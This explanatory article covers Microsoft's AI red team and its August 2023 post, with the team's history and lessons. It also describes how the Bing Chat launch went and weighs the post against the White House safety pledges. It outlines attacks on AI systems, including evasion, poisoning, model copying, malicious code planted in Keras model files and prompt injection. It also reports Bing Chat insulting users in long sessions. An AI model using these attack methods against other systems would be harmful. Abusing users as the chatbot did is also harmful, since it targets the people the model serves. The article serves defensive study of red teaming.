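# Microsoft's August 2023 Post on Its AI Red Team: History, Methods and Reception

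## Microsoft's AI red team from 2018 to mid-2023

Microsoft published the blog post "Microsoft AI Red Team building future of safer AI" on 7 August 2023, just over two weeks after it and six other AI companies made voluntary safety pledges at the White House. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded the company's AI red team, wrote the post. The team's specialists attack Microsoft's own AI systems to find failures before customers or criminals do. His post recounted the team's work since 2018 and offered five lessons for security professionals who want to test AI systems themselves.

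### Red teaming and attacks on machine learning

In computer security, a red team is a group of experts who attack their own organization with its permission. They use the tools and methods of real intruders and report the weaknesses they find so that others can fix them. The name comes from Cold War exercises in which the US Defense Department had red teams play the Soviets and blue teams play the United States and its allies, according to Susanna Ray's *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, a Microsoft feature from July 2024. Microsoft also runs red teams against its ordinary cloud services. Microsoft's *Red Teaming* called the company's approach "Assume Breach." Defenders assume that an intruder will get in, and the red team's attacks let them practice detecting and responding to one.

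Software that uses machine learning gives attackers an additional target, the model. Developers train a model on examples rather than writing its rules by hand, so its answers depend on both the training data and the current input, and an attacker can tamper with either.

Tampering with the input is called evasion. In *Red-teaming AI with CounterFit*, an episode of Microsoft's Security Unlocked podcast, Will Pearce described it as giving a model whatever input produces the output you want. Pearce led red teaming for Microsoft's machine learning security group in 2021. A spammer, for example, can reword a message until it gets past the filter. Pearce's team had tried evasion on expense claims, where changing the 2 on a $20 receipt to a 3 gains the claimant $10. A confident misreading can go through without human review because many such systems, he said, send a claim to a person only when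 the model's confidence falls below some level, such as 90%.

Poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from. It happened to Tay, a Twitter chatbot for 18- to 24-year-olds that Microsoft launched in 2016. Tay used its conversations as further training data. Users coordinated to feed it abuse, the chatbot began to repeat it, and Microsoft withdrew Tay within 24 hours. The incident appears in *Case Studies Page*, a collection of attacks that Microsoft, the research organization MITRE and others compiled.

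An attacker can also steal a model by copying its behavior. Before he joined Microsoft, Pearce did this to a commercial spam filter that included its score for each message in the email's header. He and a colleague sent it a large public archive of Enron emails, collected the scores, and trained their own model to reproduce them. They could then study the copy to learn which words the original treated as good or bad. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) reports that attackers usually steal a model as a step toward evading it.

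Large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, added new kinds of failure. They take instructions in ordinary language and do not reliably separate their developer's instructions from other text. This makes prompt injection possible, in which text from a user or a third party makes a model act against its developer's instructions. The models can also fail with no attacker present, by inventing facts, repeating stereotypes or producing violent material in response to an innocent question. Microsoft groups this second kind of failure under "responsible AI", and its red team took on these harms last.

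### The founding and an early cloud test

When Siva Kumar started the team, by his own account, few people in industry took attacks on machine learning seriously. Academics had warned of such attacks since 2002 and had tricked an image classifier into labeling a panda as a gibbon. Practitioners dismissed the warnings because they did not think the findings applied to their own systems, he wrote in a 2025 SC Media column, *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team*. His team's mandate was to make AI systems fail by any means necessary and so show that the academic attacks were practical.

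The year of the founding is slightly uncertain. Siva Kumar gave 2018 in the August 2023 post and again in his SC Media column, but CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026), for which he gave an interview, says he launched the team in 2019. Ray's feature gives 2018 on Microsoft's site but 2019 in a translated copy that the Brazilian software association ABES republished. The two versions also describe Siva Kumar's job differently, so Microsoft may well have revised its text after ABES copied it, though the copy may instead contain an error. Siva Kumar's own signed statements make 2018 the better supported date, but all of these accounts come from years after the founding.

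In one early operation, the red team targeted a Microsoft cloud system that used machine learning to assign hardware in response to customers' requests. SoS-VO's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models* summarized a conference talk in which Hyrum Anderson, principal architect of the company's Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning group, described the operation. The team built an offline copy of the system and found inputs that could lead to a denial of service, in which legitimate users lose access. Because cloud customers share physical machines, an attacker who can influence how hardware is assigned could deliberately become a "noisy neighbor", a customer whose workload takes resources the others need.

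*Case Studies Page* describes step by step what may be the same operation, against an unnamed internal service on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The testers first gathered information about the model. Using a valid account, they found the model file and training data, which let them search offline for inputs that would mislead the model. They then sent those inputs to the running service through an exposed programming interface, disrupting the service. Anderson's talk, as summarized, covers only the offline part, so the match is uncertain. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, credits the Azure exercise to the Microsoft AI Red Team.

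The Azure attack depended heavily on ordinary intrusion. Without the account and the files it gave them access to, the testers would have had a much harder search. A company that guarded both well would have blocked this route even if it knew nothing about adversarial inputs. The team returned to this point repeatedly over the following years.

### The Threat Matrix, Counterfit and the risk framework

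In October 2020 Microsoft and MITRE, which runs research centers for the US government, released the Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Matrix, a table of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against machine learning systems. MITRE named eleven other contributors, including IBM, Nvidia, Bosch, Airbus and the University of Toronto. The matrix was meant for security analysts, who watch a company's networks for intruders. It was arranged like ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalog of ordinary intrusion techniques, so that analysts would not have to learn a new scheme. TechTalks' *The security threat of adversarial machine learning is real* (2020) welcomed it as a consolidated view of the subject, though one still at an early stage.

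Microsoft justified the project with a survey of 28 organizations, of which 25 lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems, and with a "notable increase" in attacks on commercial systems over four years. The second claim is harder to accept, because researchers or corporate red teams carried out eight of the eleven incidents in *Case Studies Page*. The other three involved hostile outsiders: Tay, a flood of altered ransomware samples on a virus-sharing site, and a fraud that fed fake video to a face recognition system. Pearce said on the podcast the next year that attacking machine learning was "not really on the radar of attackers" and that the point of his work was to get ahead of them.

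By December 2021 the matrix had become MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. The data file for MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) includes revisions as recent as May 2026.

Counterfit, the team's testing tool, began as a set of attack scripts that Pearce wrote for his own use. Writing a separate script for every attack took too long given the variety of models inside Microsoft, so he combined them into one command-line program. It provided a common interface to existing libraries of attack algorithms, mainly the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and TextAttack, and used terms from hacking tools that security testers already knew. Testers could use it on models that handled text, images or other data, run many attacks automatically, and log each input and output. Microsoft used it to scan its own AI services in operation and was trying it out on models still in development. Counterfit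 did not stop attacks, as Pearce acknowledged when an interviewer asked how it would protect a model from theft. Defenders could instead scan a model repeatedly to check whether their repairs had worked.

Siva Kumar's post gives the wrong year for Counterfit's release. He wrote that the team "created and open sourced" it in 2020, but the release announcement cites a January 2021 report by the consultancy Gartner. A notice on Microsoft's community forum, *New Blog Post* (JasonCohen1892, 2021), repeats the announcement's opening words and is dated 3 May 2021. The podcast's hosts gave the same date. Pearce had been at Microsoft for about nine months by then, so he may have written the first scripts in 2020, which would explain the error.

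The third publication, Microsoft's *Best practices for AI security risk management*, came out on 9 December 2021 and introduced a framework for auditing the security of an AI system. The framework covers the system's whole life, from data collection through training to deployment, as well as outside suppliers and plans for backup and recovery. For each stage it lists threats and recommended practices, so that an organization can compare these practices with its own and track its progress. Microsoft intended it for everyone involved in such a system, including model designers, engineers, security architects and analysts. The company also argued that relying too much on the academic study of adversarial inputs "oversimplifies the problem in practice", because an attacker may find it easier to go through the surrounding software. In the same announcement, Microsoft introduced an expanded version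 of Counterfit, with attacks that copy a model or extract information about its training data.

Tech Brew's *How Microsoft and Google use AI red teams to “stress test” their systems* (2022) describes the team's work just before language models changed it. Team member Amanda Minnich had to break into a Microsoft partner's machine learning system, starting from a single block of code. She tried to confuse the system with one image, then with several, and finally gained control by replaying a sequence of images in a loop. Projects typically took between six weeks and three months. A board of executives from different parts of Microsoft governed the team. The company would not disclose what share of its AI projects went to the red team or how it chose them.

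### Work with MITRE and Hugging Face in 2023

In March 2023 Microsoft published an experiment in which the team played an attacker who knew ordinary hacking but nothing about machine learning. The attack exploited developers' common habit of downloading ready-made models from public collections. Some model files can hold program code as well as numbers. For example, the Lambda layer in the Keras software library lets a developer store a custom formula inside a model. The testers put malicious code there instead, so anyone who loaded the model would also load the malware. Microsoft then worked with Hugging Face, which runs one of the most popular collections, on a scanner to help protect users against this kind of threat.

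The company announced a second collaboration, with MITRE, at the same time. MITRE (2023) described Arsenal, an add-on to CALDERA, MITRE's program for simulating intrusions. Arsenal lets CALDERA launch attacks from Counterfit's library. It was for security staff without a deep background in machine learning, and let them include a model in a simulated attack on a whole company network. The first version had a limited number of attacker profiles, and the partners planned to add more as researchers documented new attacks.

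### From security to responsible AI harms

Until 2022 the team's mission was security. Siva Kumar told Tech Brew that his colleagues looked for flaws in open-source components and tested whether an outsider could steal a model or reconstruct its private training data. The same article described a different kind of program at Google, where staff checked, for example, whether an image classifier worked equally well across skin tones. Pearce mentioned in 2021 that Microsoft's testers could force language models to say racist things, but he gave this as another example of making a model do what an attacker wants.

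Siva Kumar attributes the change to GPT-4. He wrote in SC Media that his team got access to the model before the public release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and found that the team's tools, procedures and classification of failures did not work on it. "In essence, we had to start all over again," he wrote. This was probably partly because the older attacks had a definite target, such as making a filter label spam as safe, whereas a chatbot's reply has no single correct label and somebody has to judge whether it is harmful.

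The range of people likely to cause problems had also widened. Siva Kumar told CSO Online that in 2019 he would have described his job as imitating hostile states and other advanced attackers. Now the team also had to imitate ordinary users who mean no harm and what it calls "a teenager with a potty mouth", who has plenty of time but no technical skill.

Forough Poursabzi, of Microsoft's committee on AI ethics, was already leading researchers who studied whether generative AI could harm people or society, with or without an attacker. Ray reported that this group and the red team merged and added a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist, among others, but she did not say when. Security and responsible AI experts had worked together on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, before its release in February 2023. Yet in the March announcement Microsoft still called the red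 team the "AI Security Red Team", placed it within its threat intelligence division, and listed only security researchers and engineers as members. By August Siva Kumar was using "AI red teaming" to mean both security and responsible AI testing.

He did not mention in the August post that the team's older tools had not worked on GPT-4. The post presents Counterfit as an achievement, which is partly fair, since companies still run many classifiers of the kind it was built to attack. But most of the post's advice is about generative AI, which the team had been working on for perhaps a year.

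## What the August 2023 post says and how the press received it

Siva Kumar wrote the August post for security professionals, who knew how to attack a network but might never have tested a chatbot. He wanted to explain how AI red teaming resembles and differs from conventional red teaming. Microsoft hoped that more organizations would then test their own AI systems and make better use of the red teams and AI teams they already had.

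### Two levels of testing

According to the post, AI red teaming generally takes place at two levels: the base model, such as GPT-4, and the application, such as Security Copilot, a Microsoft product that uses GPT-4 in the background.

Base model testing can start early and reveals how people might misuse the model, what it can do and where it fails. Developers can use the results to improve the next version or decide which products the model suits. Work on Bing Chat began with such testing. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), an account of the product's safeguards, the company and OpenAI started examining GPT-4 in late summer 2022. They tested it without additional safeguards and tried to make it produce harmful answers.

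Application testing covers everything around the model. For each reply, Bing Chat sends GPT-4 the user's message, the recent conversation, the metaprompt and the top search results, and a fault can come from any of them. CTech's *Bird's eye view*, an interview with Microsoft's Responsible AI Leader Sarah Bird, gives an example from spring 2023. ChatGPT had invented a harassment accusation against an American law professor, who wrote a newspaper column about the error. Bing then repeated the accusation and cited his column as a source. Testing GPT-4 alone would probably have missed this failure, since it seems to have depended on a page Bing retrieved.

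Testing only the application would miss different problems. If a filter blocks a harmful answer, testers may never learn that the model produces it, and the same answer can turn up later in a product with a weaker filter.

### Scope, users and constant change

The first of the post's five lessons is that AI red teaming now covers more than security. Testers may still pursue conventional goals, such as stealing the model, but they also have to try prompt injection and poisoning and look for responsible AI harms. Siva Kumar's examples of these harms are stereotyping and glorifying violence. He argued that a company that finds such problems early can decide which defenses to pay for first. Microsoft (2023), in a paper for that year's UK AI Safety Summit, added privacy harms, in which a model gives out personal information, whether correct or invented.

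The wider scope makes results harder to judge. Testers can usually agree on whether they have stolen a model, but they need a written standard to decide whether a reply is hateful. Bird told CTech that Microsoft's hate speech guidelines for expert linguists ran to 20 pages.

The second lesson is that testers should play regular users as well as attackers, because a chatbot can fail even when no one is attacking it. Bing Chat's testers played both roles.

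Siva Kumar's third point is that AI systems keep changing. Developers may rewrite a metaprompt in response to feedback, and in his team's experience AI systems change faster than conventional software. A test result applies only to the version tested. He recommended several rounds of red teaming, along with automated measurement and monitoring over time.

Bing Chat's development supports his claim. Willison (2023), in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing*, quoted Mikhail Parakhin, a senior Microsoft executive responsible for Bing, on the coming release of "Prompt v96", less than three weeks after launch. It is unclear from the number how many versions reached users, but Parakhin added that his team had "iterated on prompts a lot".

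### Repeated attempts and measurement

The fourth lesson is to try the same attack more than once. A generative model usually chooses each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies, and an attack that fails at first may work later. Siva Kumar's team accounted for this by running several rounds of tests within one operation, and Microsoft also invested in automation.

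The post gives no figures, but an invented example shows how much repetition matters. Suppose that a prompt produces a harmful reply in 2% of attempts, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of seeing the failure at least once in n attempts is then

1 − (1 − 0.02)^n

| Attempts | Chance of seeing the failure at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | about 18% |
| 50 | about 64% |
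| 150 | about 95% |

A tester who tries the prompt ten times and sees nothing wrong has learned very little. Even with 50 attempts, the tester would miss the failure more than a third of the time.

Finding a failure also does not show how common it is. In 50 attempts at this 2% rate, a tester is about as likely to see no failures as exactly one, and has an 8% chance of seeing three or more. The tester could therefore estimate the rate as zero, or as 6%. Estimating it to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, would take about 3,000 scored replies.

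A second reason to treat searching for failures and systematic measurement as different jobs is that a good searcher keeps changing the prompt in whatever direction looks promising. The searcher's success rate is therefore a poor guide to how often customers will meet the failure. Measurement requires a fixed set of conversations and consistent scoring, but it can only count kinds of failure that somebody has already found and defined through searching.

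Microsoft made the same distinction in its account of Bing and described how its measurement worked. Experts wrote templates for conversations that might lead to harmful content. A program played the user in these conversations with Bing, and GPT-4 labeled the results using guidelines adapted from those linguists follow. Staff refined the guidelines until GPT-4's labels largely agreed with human ones, then used the labels to calculate a score for how well Bing avoided harmful content. Microsoft reported that by 2024 separate groups did the two jobs, with the red team sending each problem it found to a Responsible AI Measurement Team.

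The post overstates the contrast with conventional red teaming. Siva Kumar wrote that in conventional red teaming, using the same technique on the same input "would always produce the same output", though he softened this to "generally" in the next sentence. Some ordinary software flaws depend on timing. If two withdrawals from a bank account arrive almost together, a badly written program may check the balance for both before subtracting either, and pay out too much. An attacker may have to try many times before this works, so experienced security testers already know that one failed attempt proves little. Generative AI is new in that the variation affects nearly every reply. A timing flaw affects one part of a program, and a programmer can usually trace it to particular lines of code and correct them.

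### Defense in depth and the linked resources

The fifth lesson is that fixing AI failures takes defense in depth, partly because a language model's harmful replies seldom come from a faulty line of code. Siva Kumar compared the problem to phishing, which companies fight by both hardening their computers and trying to detect malicious links. For AI systems, he listed classifiers that flag harmful content, a metaprompt that guides the model, and limits on "conversational drift", the tendency of a long chat to stray from its intended tone.

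These safeguards act at different points in Bing Chat. The metaprompt steers the model as it writes. Classifiers check the user's message and the reply, and if they flag either one, Bing may withhold the reply, change the subject or send the user to ordinary search results. A cap on the number of exchanges ends the conversation before it can drift far.

The post closes with links to other Microsoft material, including a guide for customers building on OpenAI's models through Azure. The guide explains how to assemble a red team, set its goals and carry out the work. In what appears to be the current version, Microsoft advises teams to start with open-ended testing and turn the results into a list of harms, with definitions and examples, for later testers. It also suggests that teams keep adding to the list and use factors such as severity to decide what to test next.

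Most of the other links concern machine learning in general. They include a "bug bar" for ranking the seriousness of attacks, a risk assessment checklist for engineers, and advice for developers on anticipating attacks on their systems. The links also include Microsoft's internal standard for responsible AI and a catalog of machine learning failures that the company compiled with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. The Azure guide would probably be the most direct help to a security team new to chatbots.

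### Bing Chat as the main example

Siva Kumar used Bing Chat to show that red teaming had changed how Microsoft releases products. He wrote that dozens of security and responsible AI experts spent hundreds of hours probing it before release, in addition to the earlier work on GPT-4. Their findings informed measurement and safeguards "before the product shipped". He did not say whether the hours were a total for the team. If they were, each expert may have spent only about ten hours probing it.

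Microsoft opened its AI chatbot to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023, and the press soon reported strange conversations with it. WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023), an NPR report, describes one in which the chatbot insulted an Associated Press reporter's looks and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. In another, it called itself Sydney, an old Microsoft code name, and told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that it loved him.

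Microsoft offered an explanation on 15 February in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week. In sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or depart from its intended tone. Microsoft believed that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes matched the tone of the user's messages. Parakhin told Willison more specifically that if users kept writing rude or strange things, the model could lose track of who had said what and start predicting the user's next message instead of replying. He called this a "vector of attack we missed initially".

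On 17 February Microsoft limited users to 5 exchanges per session and 50 per day, then raised the limits to 6 and 60 a few days later. Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Sidebar In Stable Edge Browser & Bing Chat Limits Increase* (2023) reported that they had reached 15 and 150 by 14 March. This cap is the protection against conversational drift that Siva Kumar recommended in August. Microsoft had written in April that it learned about the problem during the preview, so public users contributed at least as much to this safeguard as the red team did.

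The Decoder's *Microsoft explains how it's Red Teaming GPT-4 and other AI models* called Bing Chat an odd example to choose. It wrote that Microsoft had intentionally launched an unsafe version and that the chatbot did not seem to have gone through extensive security testing. It also mentioned a reported warning from OpenAI. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*, summarizing a Wall Street Journal story, said OpenAI had cautioned against rushing GPT-4 into Bing without further training.

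The best reply is that the preview was itself part of the testing. In an interview published by Microsoft, Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, said that the company expected new problems and released Bing gradually "so we could learn from early users". Yusuf Mehdi, a corporate vice president, told NPR that the bad conversations were a handful among about a million "tester previews". A small team cannot reliably find failures that rare. If one conversation in 100,000 goes wrong at random, testers would need about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Bird likewise said in her CTech interview, published the day after Siva Kumar's post, that the technology "was not fully tested until it reached the users".

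But the failures Microsoft described were concentrated in long sessions, so testers who repeated short conversations could have missed them however many times they tried. A few testers told to chat for two hours and be rude might have found the problem in a day. Hundreds of hours would have left plenty of time for this. Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge*, the update that first relaxed the limits, nevertheless described long and intricate sessions as something the company would not "typically find with internal testing". This excuse is weak because users had already provoked Microsoft's earlier chatbot, Tay, into failing.

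Microsoft had also received complaints. Mollman (2023), in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, reported that a user in India had posted similar abuse from a chatbot named Sydney on the company's support forum on 23 November 2022. A second user described conversations from December and early January in the same thread, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird*. The customer service representative who answered did not seem to understand the complaint. Semafor reported that Parakhin first said there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type", then acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

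How serious this warning was depends on which model the Indian users had. Microsoft said in 2023 that its tests in India used earlier models. In a June 2024 New York Times story carried by the NZ Herald, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said he had heard that Microsoft tested the new Bing in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Some OpenAI employees believed that this version contained GPT-4. A Microsoft spokesperson denied that the tests used any OpenAI model. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) reports that Microsoft has since confirmed that the tests used GPT-4. If so, the complaints were about an early version of the product that Microsoft's experts were preparing for release, and somebody should have passed them on.

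Testing before release did not prevent a conspicuous failure, and Parakhin's admission suggests that the testers overlooked at least one way to cause it. Microsoft has not disclosed which other failures its experts found and fixed, so the episode does not prove The Decoder's inference that the testing was superficial. It also does not show whether the testers thought Bing Chat was ready. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, told NPR that Microsoft had not released the chatbot responsibly. He was criticizing the decision to launch, which executives could have made against the testers' advice or with their support.

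### Other coverage and what the post leaves out

Other outlets mostly summarized the post. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Shares Guidance and Resources for AI Red Teams* listed the lessons and resources and noted that Google had introduced its own AI red team a few weeks earlier, but did not mention Bing Chat. It dated the start of Microsoft's AI red teaming to more than two decades ago, perhaps because the post mentions the 20th anniversary of a company memo on trustworthy computing.

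ZDNet's *Microsoft's red team has monitored AI since 2018* (2023) used Bing Chat as an example of testing at two levels and of looking for failures that regular users might encounter. But it did not mention the chatbot's behavior in February, and it ended by suggesting that measures like Microsoft's should help ease concerns about AI. It also attributed the five lessons to five years of experience, although the team had worked on generative AI for only about a year.

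None of this coverage pointed out how little evidence the post contains. Siva Kumar did not report how many failures his team had found in any product, how serious they were, or how many remained at release. He gave no measurements from before and after a fix, so readers cannot tell whether classifiers, metaprompts or conversation limits helped most. He also described no case where the team's findings stopped or delayed a release.

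Microsoft had reasons to leave some of this out, since details of an unfixed flaw would help attackers. But it could still have published totals or described a problem it had already fixed. The team later included case studies in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which expanded the list to eight lessons.

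## The post as evidence for the White House commitments

Microsoft made two sets of commitments in July 2023 and has not always distinguished between them since. On 21 July it joined Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta and OpenAI in making the eight White House commitments. The same day, Microsoft endorsed all eight and announced further commitments of its own in *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI*. Both sets include red teaming, but they differ on which models need testing and who has to test them.

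### What Microsoft promised

The first White House commitment was to red-team models or systems both internally and externally. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, reprint the wording. For every major public release of a new model within scope, companies would draw on "independent domain experts" and give significant attention to five areas:

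- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as making weapons easier to develop
- cyber capabilities, such as help with finding or exploiting software flaws
- the effects of connecting a model to tools and other systems, including physical ones
- a model's capacity to copy itself, or "self-replicate"
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

A separate commitment, on public reporting, called for companies to publish the results of adversarial testing.

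The July commitments covered only models more powerful overall than the best of the day, among which the text named GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 2. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model. Microsoft relied largely on OpenAI for its most capable models in 2023, so OpenAI, which had signed the same pledge, would do much of the testing of a new one.

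Microsoft's own commitments address this division of labor. In a list of 14 items dated 19 July, Microsoft (2023) said it would refer Azure customers who used OpenAI's models to OpenAI's published red-teaming results. For high-risk applications, it would choose testers independent of the product team, a practice it said it had adopted from financial services. It promised testing by outside experts only for new, highly capable models that it might train itself. These tests would take place before release and cover dangerous capabilities.

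Microsoft promised to share summaries of the testing with "key stakeholders as appropriate", but it did not define the stakeholders, so it could keep this promise without publishing anything. An internal team could satisfy the promise about high-risk applications, as long as it did not report to the people building the product. The promise of external testers had no immediate effect, because it applied only if Microsoft trained a model of the right kind.

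### How Microsoft used the post

Microsoft made its clearest use of the August post in October 2023, when the UK government asked AI companies to describe their safety policies before its AI Safety Summit. Microsoft organized its reply around the government's nine areas of practice. It began each section with a list of the related July pledges, using color to distinguish its own pledges from the White House commitments.

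The section on red teaming cites Siva Kumar's post in three footnotes. One cites it for the statement that Microsoft established its AI red team in 2018, and another for the statement that testers of Bing Chat looked for harm to ordinary users as well as openings for attackers. The last, which also cites a second document, concerns the need to repeat attempts. The post supports all three of these narrow claims.

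Microsoft did not cite the post as a source for the promises themselves. The company wrote that it was "implementing processes" to have its AI red team test every generative AI product it rated high risk, and it described the team as independent of product groups and of the groups that build base models. It said it was still "building out" the capacity to organize external testers. The footnote to that sentence cites Microsoft's own July commitments.

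In *Progress with our AI commitments*, a shorter statement released alongside the paper, Microsoft made the stronger claim that its red team's work on high-risk systems was "advancing our White House Commitment on red teaming and evaluation." The claim is about the team, which had gained new members and written more internal guidance, and does not mention the post. "Advancing" a commitment can also mean anything from starting work on it to nearly completing it.

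The example in that statement is better evidence than Bing Chat. Microsoft's team had helped to red-team Bing Image Creator, building on OpenAI's own testing of DALL-E 3, which OpenAI announced in September. The White House text probably covered DALL-E 3, because it named the model's predecessor. Bing Chat ran on GPT-4, which the text treated as part of the existing frontier, and Microsoft had tested and launched Bing Chat months before anyone signed. Bing Chat, Siva Kumar's main example, therefore illustrates a practice that Microsoft already had and cannot show that the company kept a promise about later models.

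Microsoft cited the post again in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), the first of the annual reports it had promised in its own list. A footnote cites the post to support the description of the team as experts who think like attackers and probe AI applications for failures. Seven months after the summit paper, the company was still "building external red teaming capacity". It called this plan consistent with its White House commitments but cited its own list, in which it had promised outside testers only for models that it trained. The White House text called for independent experts at every major release within scope.

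Microsoft used the post in these passages as background on the team and its method. It did not say that the post fulfilled the red-teaming pledge, or that the pledge had been fulfilled at all.

### Pledge and post compared

The table sets the July promises beside what Siva Kumar described in August.

| Promise | What the post offers |
|---|---|
| **White House commitments** | |
| Internal red teaming | An account of the team, its history and its method |
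| Independent domain experts | No external testers |
| Biological, chemical and radiological risks | No tests |
| Cyber capabilities | Attacks on AI systems, but no tests of how much a model helps attackers |
| Tool use and control of physical systems | Advice to test whole applications, but no tests of this kind |
| Self-replication | No tests |
| Bias and other societal risks | Stereotyping as a harm to look for, without results |
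| **Microsoft's own commitments** | |
| Independent testers for high-risk systems | A specialist team, and its work on Bing Chat before release |
| Summaries of testing | General lessons, but no findings from a particular test |
| External testers for new models Microsoft trains | No such model or testers |

The row on cyber capabilities is the easiest to misread, because the post is largely about security. Siva Kumar's team treated the AI system as the target. The White House text addressed a model that helps someone attack a different target, for example by finding a flaw in a bank's software and writing code to exploit it. A chatbot that resists every prompt injection could still be very useful to such an attacker.

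These gaps limit what anyone can conclude from Microsoft's footnotes, though they are not faults in a post that advises security professionals. A reader who followed the footnotes in October 2023 would have learned about the team and its method, but nothing about any model covered by the pledge.

The post is also weak evidence that the pledge changed anything. Most of the work it describes predated the White House announcement, as Microsoft had acknowledged in its own list by promising to "continue" testing its systems. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did about each item, perhaps six months after making a commitment, partly to show whether the commitment changed their behavior. The summit paper was a step in this direction, since it tied policies to pledges after only three months. But it mixed new measures, such as the processes for high-risk products, with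 practices that were years old.

### Outside assessments

A year after the White House announcement, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test their models for the ability to self-replicate. The article drew on Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who had assessed companies' safety work for the website AI Lab Watch. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company tested for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor to self-replication. The article includes no response from Microsoft. Its cautious wording is appropriate because outsiders can see only whether a company has published such tests.

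Stein-Perlman thought most companies were technically meeting most of their commitments, but often weakly. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, complained that even where companies claimed comprehensive red teaming, "we don't actually know the results". He was speaking of the companies in general, but his complaint fits Microsoft's August post well.

Wang and colleagues attempted a more systematic assessment in August 2025. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies that had signed by then. For each indicator, they searched the company's own public documents up to 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers scored every item separately, and the whole group settled disagreements.

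Microsoft satisfied 22 of the 30 indicators, or 73%. This put it fourth, behind OpenAI (83%), Anthropic (80%) and Google (77%), and above the average of 53%. On red teaming, it satisfied only one of the three indicators (33%), close to the average of 35% for that commitment.

| Red-teaming indicator | Microsoft's result | Reason given by Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Internal red teaming | Yes | The AI red team looks for safety and security flaws in Microsoft's latest generative models |
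| External red teaming | No | Microsoft said it was building capacity, but not clearly that outside experts had tested its models |
| Coverage of the named risks | No | PyRIT, the team's testing tool, covered many risks but not autonomy and self-replication |

Wang and colleagues awarded Microsoft the point for internal testing based on a 2024 publication by Siva Kumar, not the August 2023 post. The post would probably have been enough for that point too, but it could not have changed either of the other two results.

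The "no" for external testing means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Microsoft may have used outside testers without announcing it, and apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish proof. Still, the result agrees with Microsoft's own description of its external capacity as unfinished in May 2024.

The standard for this indicator was also fairly low. Nvidia earned the point by taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public event in 2023 where volunteers attacked several companies' models. Wang and colleagues also cited the event in Anthropic's favor, along with the company's work with biosecurity experts. Their entry for Microsoft does not mention the challenge, so the study does not show whether Microsoft took part. If Microsoft had offered a model for testing there, it should have received the same credit as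 Nvidia. Because red teaming had only three indicators, that one point would have doubled Microsoft's red-teaming score to 67% and raised its total to 77%, level with Google.

The result on coverage depends on a debatable choice of evidence, because a team may run tests by hand that PyRIT, its tool, does not support. A company also lost the whole point if it missed any one of the named areas, and only OpenAI and Anthropic passed. The scoring was more generous elsewhere. Microsoft got full marks for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, although Stein-Perlman had pointed out a few months earlier that its program excluded jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules.

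Some of this unevenness arises because the commitments do not specify how much testing is enough. The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of items, and Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording. The paper also contains some numerical errors, including two different averages for the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but it gives the same total for Microsoft throughout.

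Wang and colleagues also gave Microsoft a point for reporting the results of adversarial testing, because the technical report for its Phi-4 language model described a red-teaming exercise and its findings. By the end of 2024, Microsoft had therefore published for one of its own models the kind of information missing from the August 2023 post. They did not give it the point for safety evaluations, because the Phi-4 results included nothing on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.

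### The External Red Team Alliance

On 27 July 2026, three years after the pledges, Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026). Siva Kumar argued that no internal team could supply all the technical knowledge, languages and regional understanding that testing now required, and that outside expertise was "essential" in many cases.

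The Alliance has two parts. In the first, Microsoft gave money to 18 university labs on six continents. *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026) reports that Tseng's lab at the University of Washington received $25,000. NYU (2026) reported a gift of the same size to its Alignment Research Group, led by Sam Bowman, for research on the longer-term effects of deploying very capable AI systems. If every lab received $25,000, the total would be $450,000.

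Some of the labs study how people can attack, manipulate or misuse AI systems, and others study how AI can help defenders. The gifts are unrestricted, and Microsoft said that it did not want to steer the research toward its products or fixed deliverables. This protects the labs' independence, but they do not have to test any Microsoft model. This part of the Alliance funds research, but it does not provide the pre-release testing that Microsoft promised in 2023.

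The second part comes closer. Microsoft is building a network of researchers, practitioners and regional experts who can join its red team's work directly, for instance when a test requires knowledge of a particular language or type of attack. They could serve as the pledge's external testers if Microsoft brought them in before releasing a model and let them examine dangerous capabilities. But the network was still being built when Microsoft announced it, much like the "external red-teaming capacity" of October 2023.

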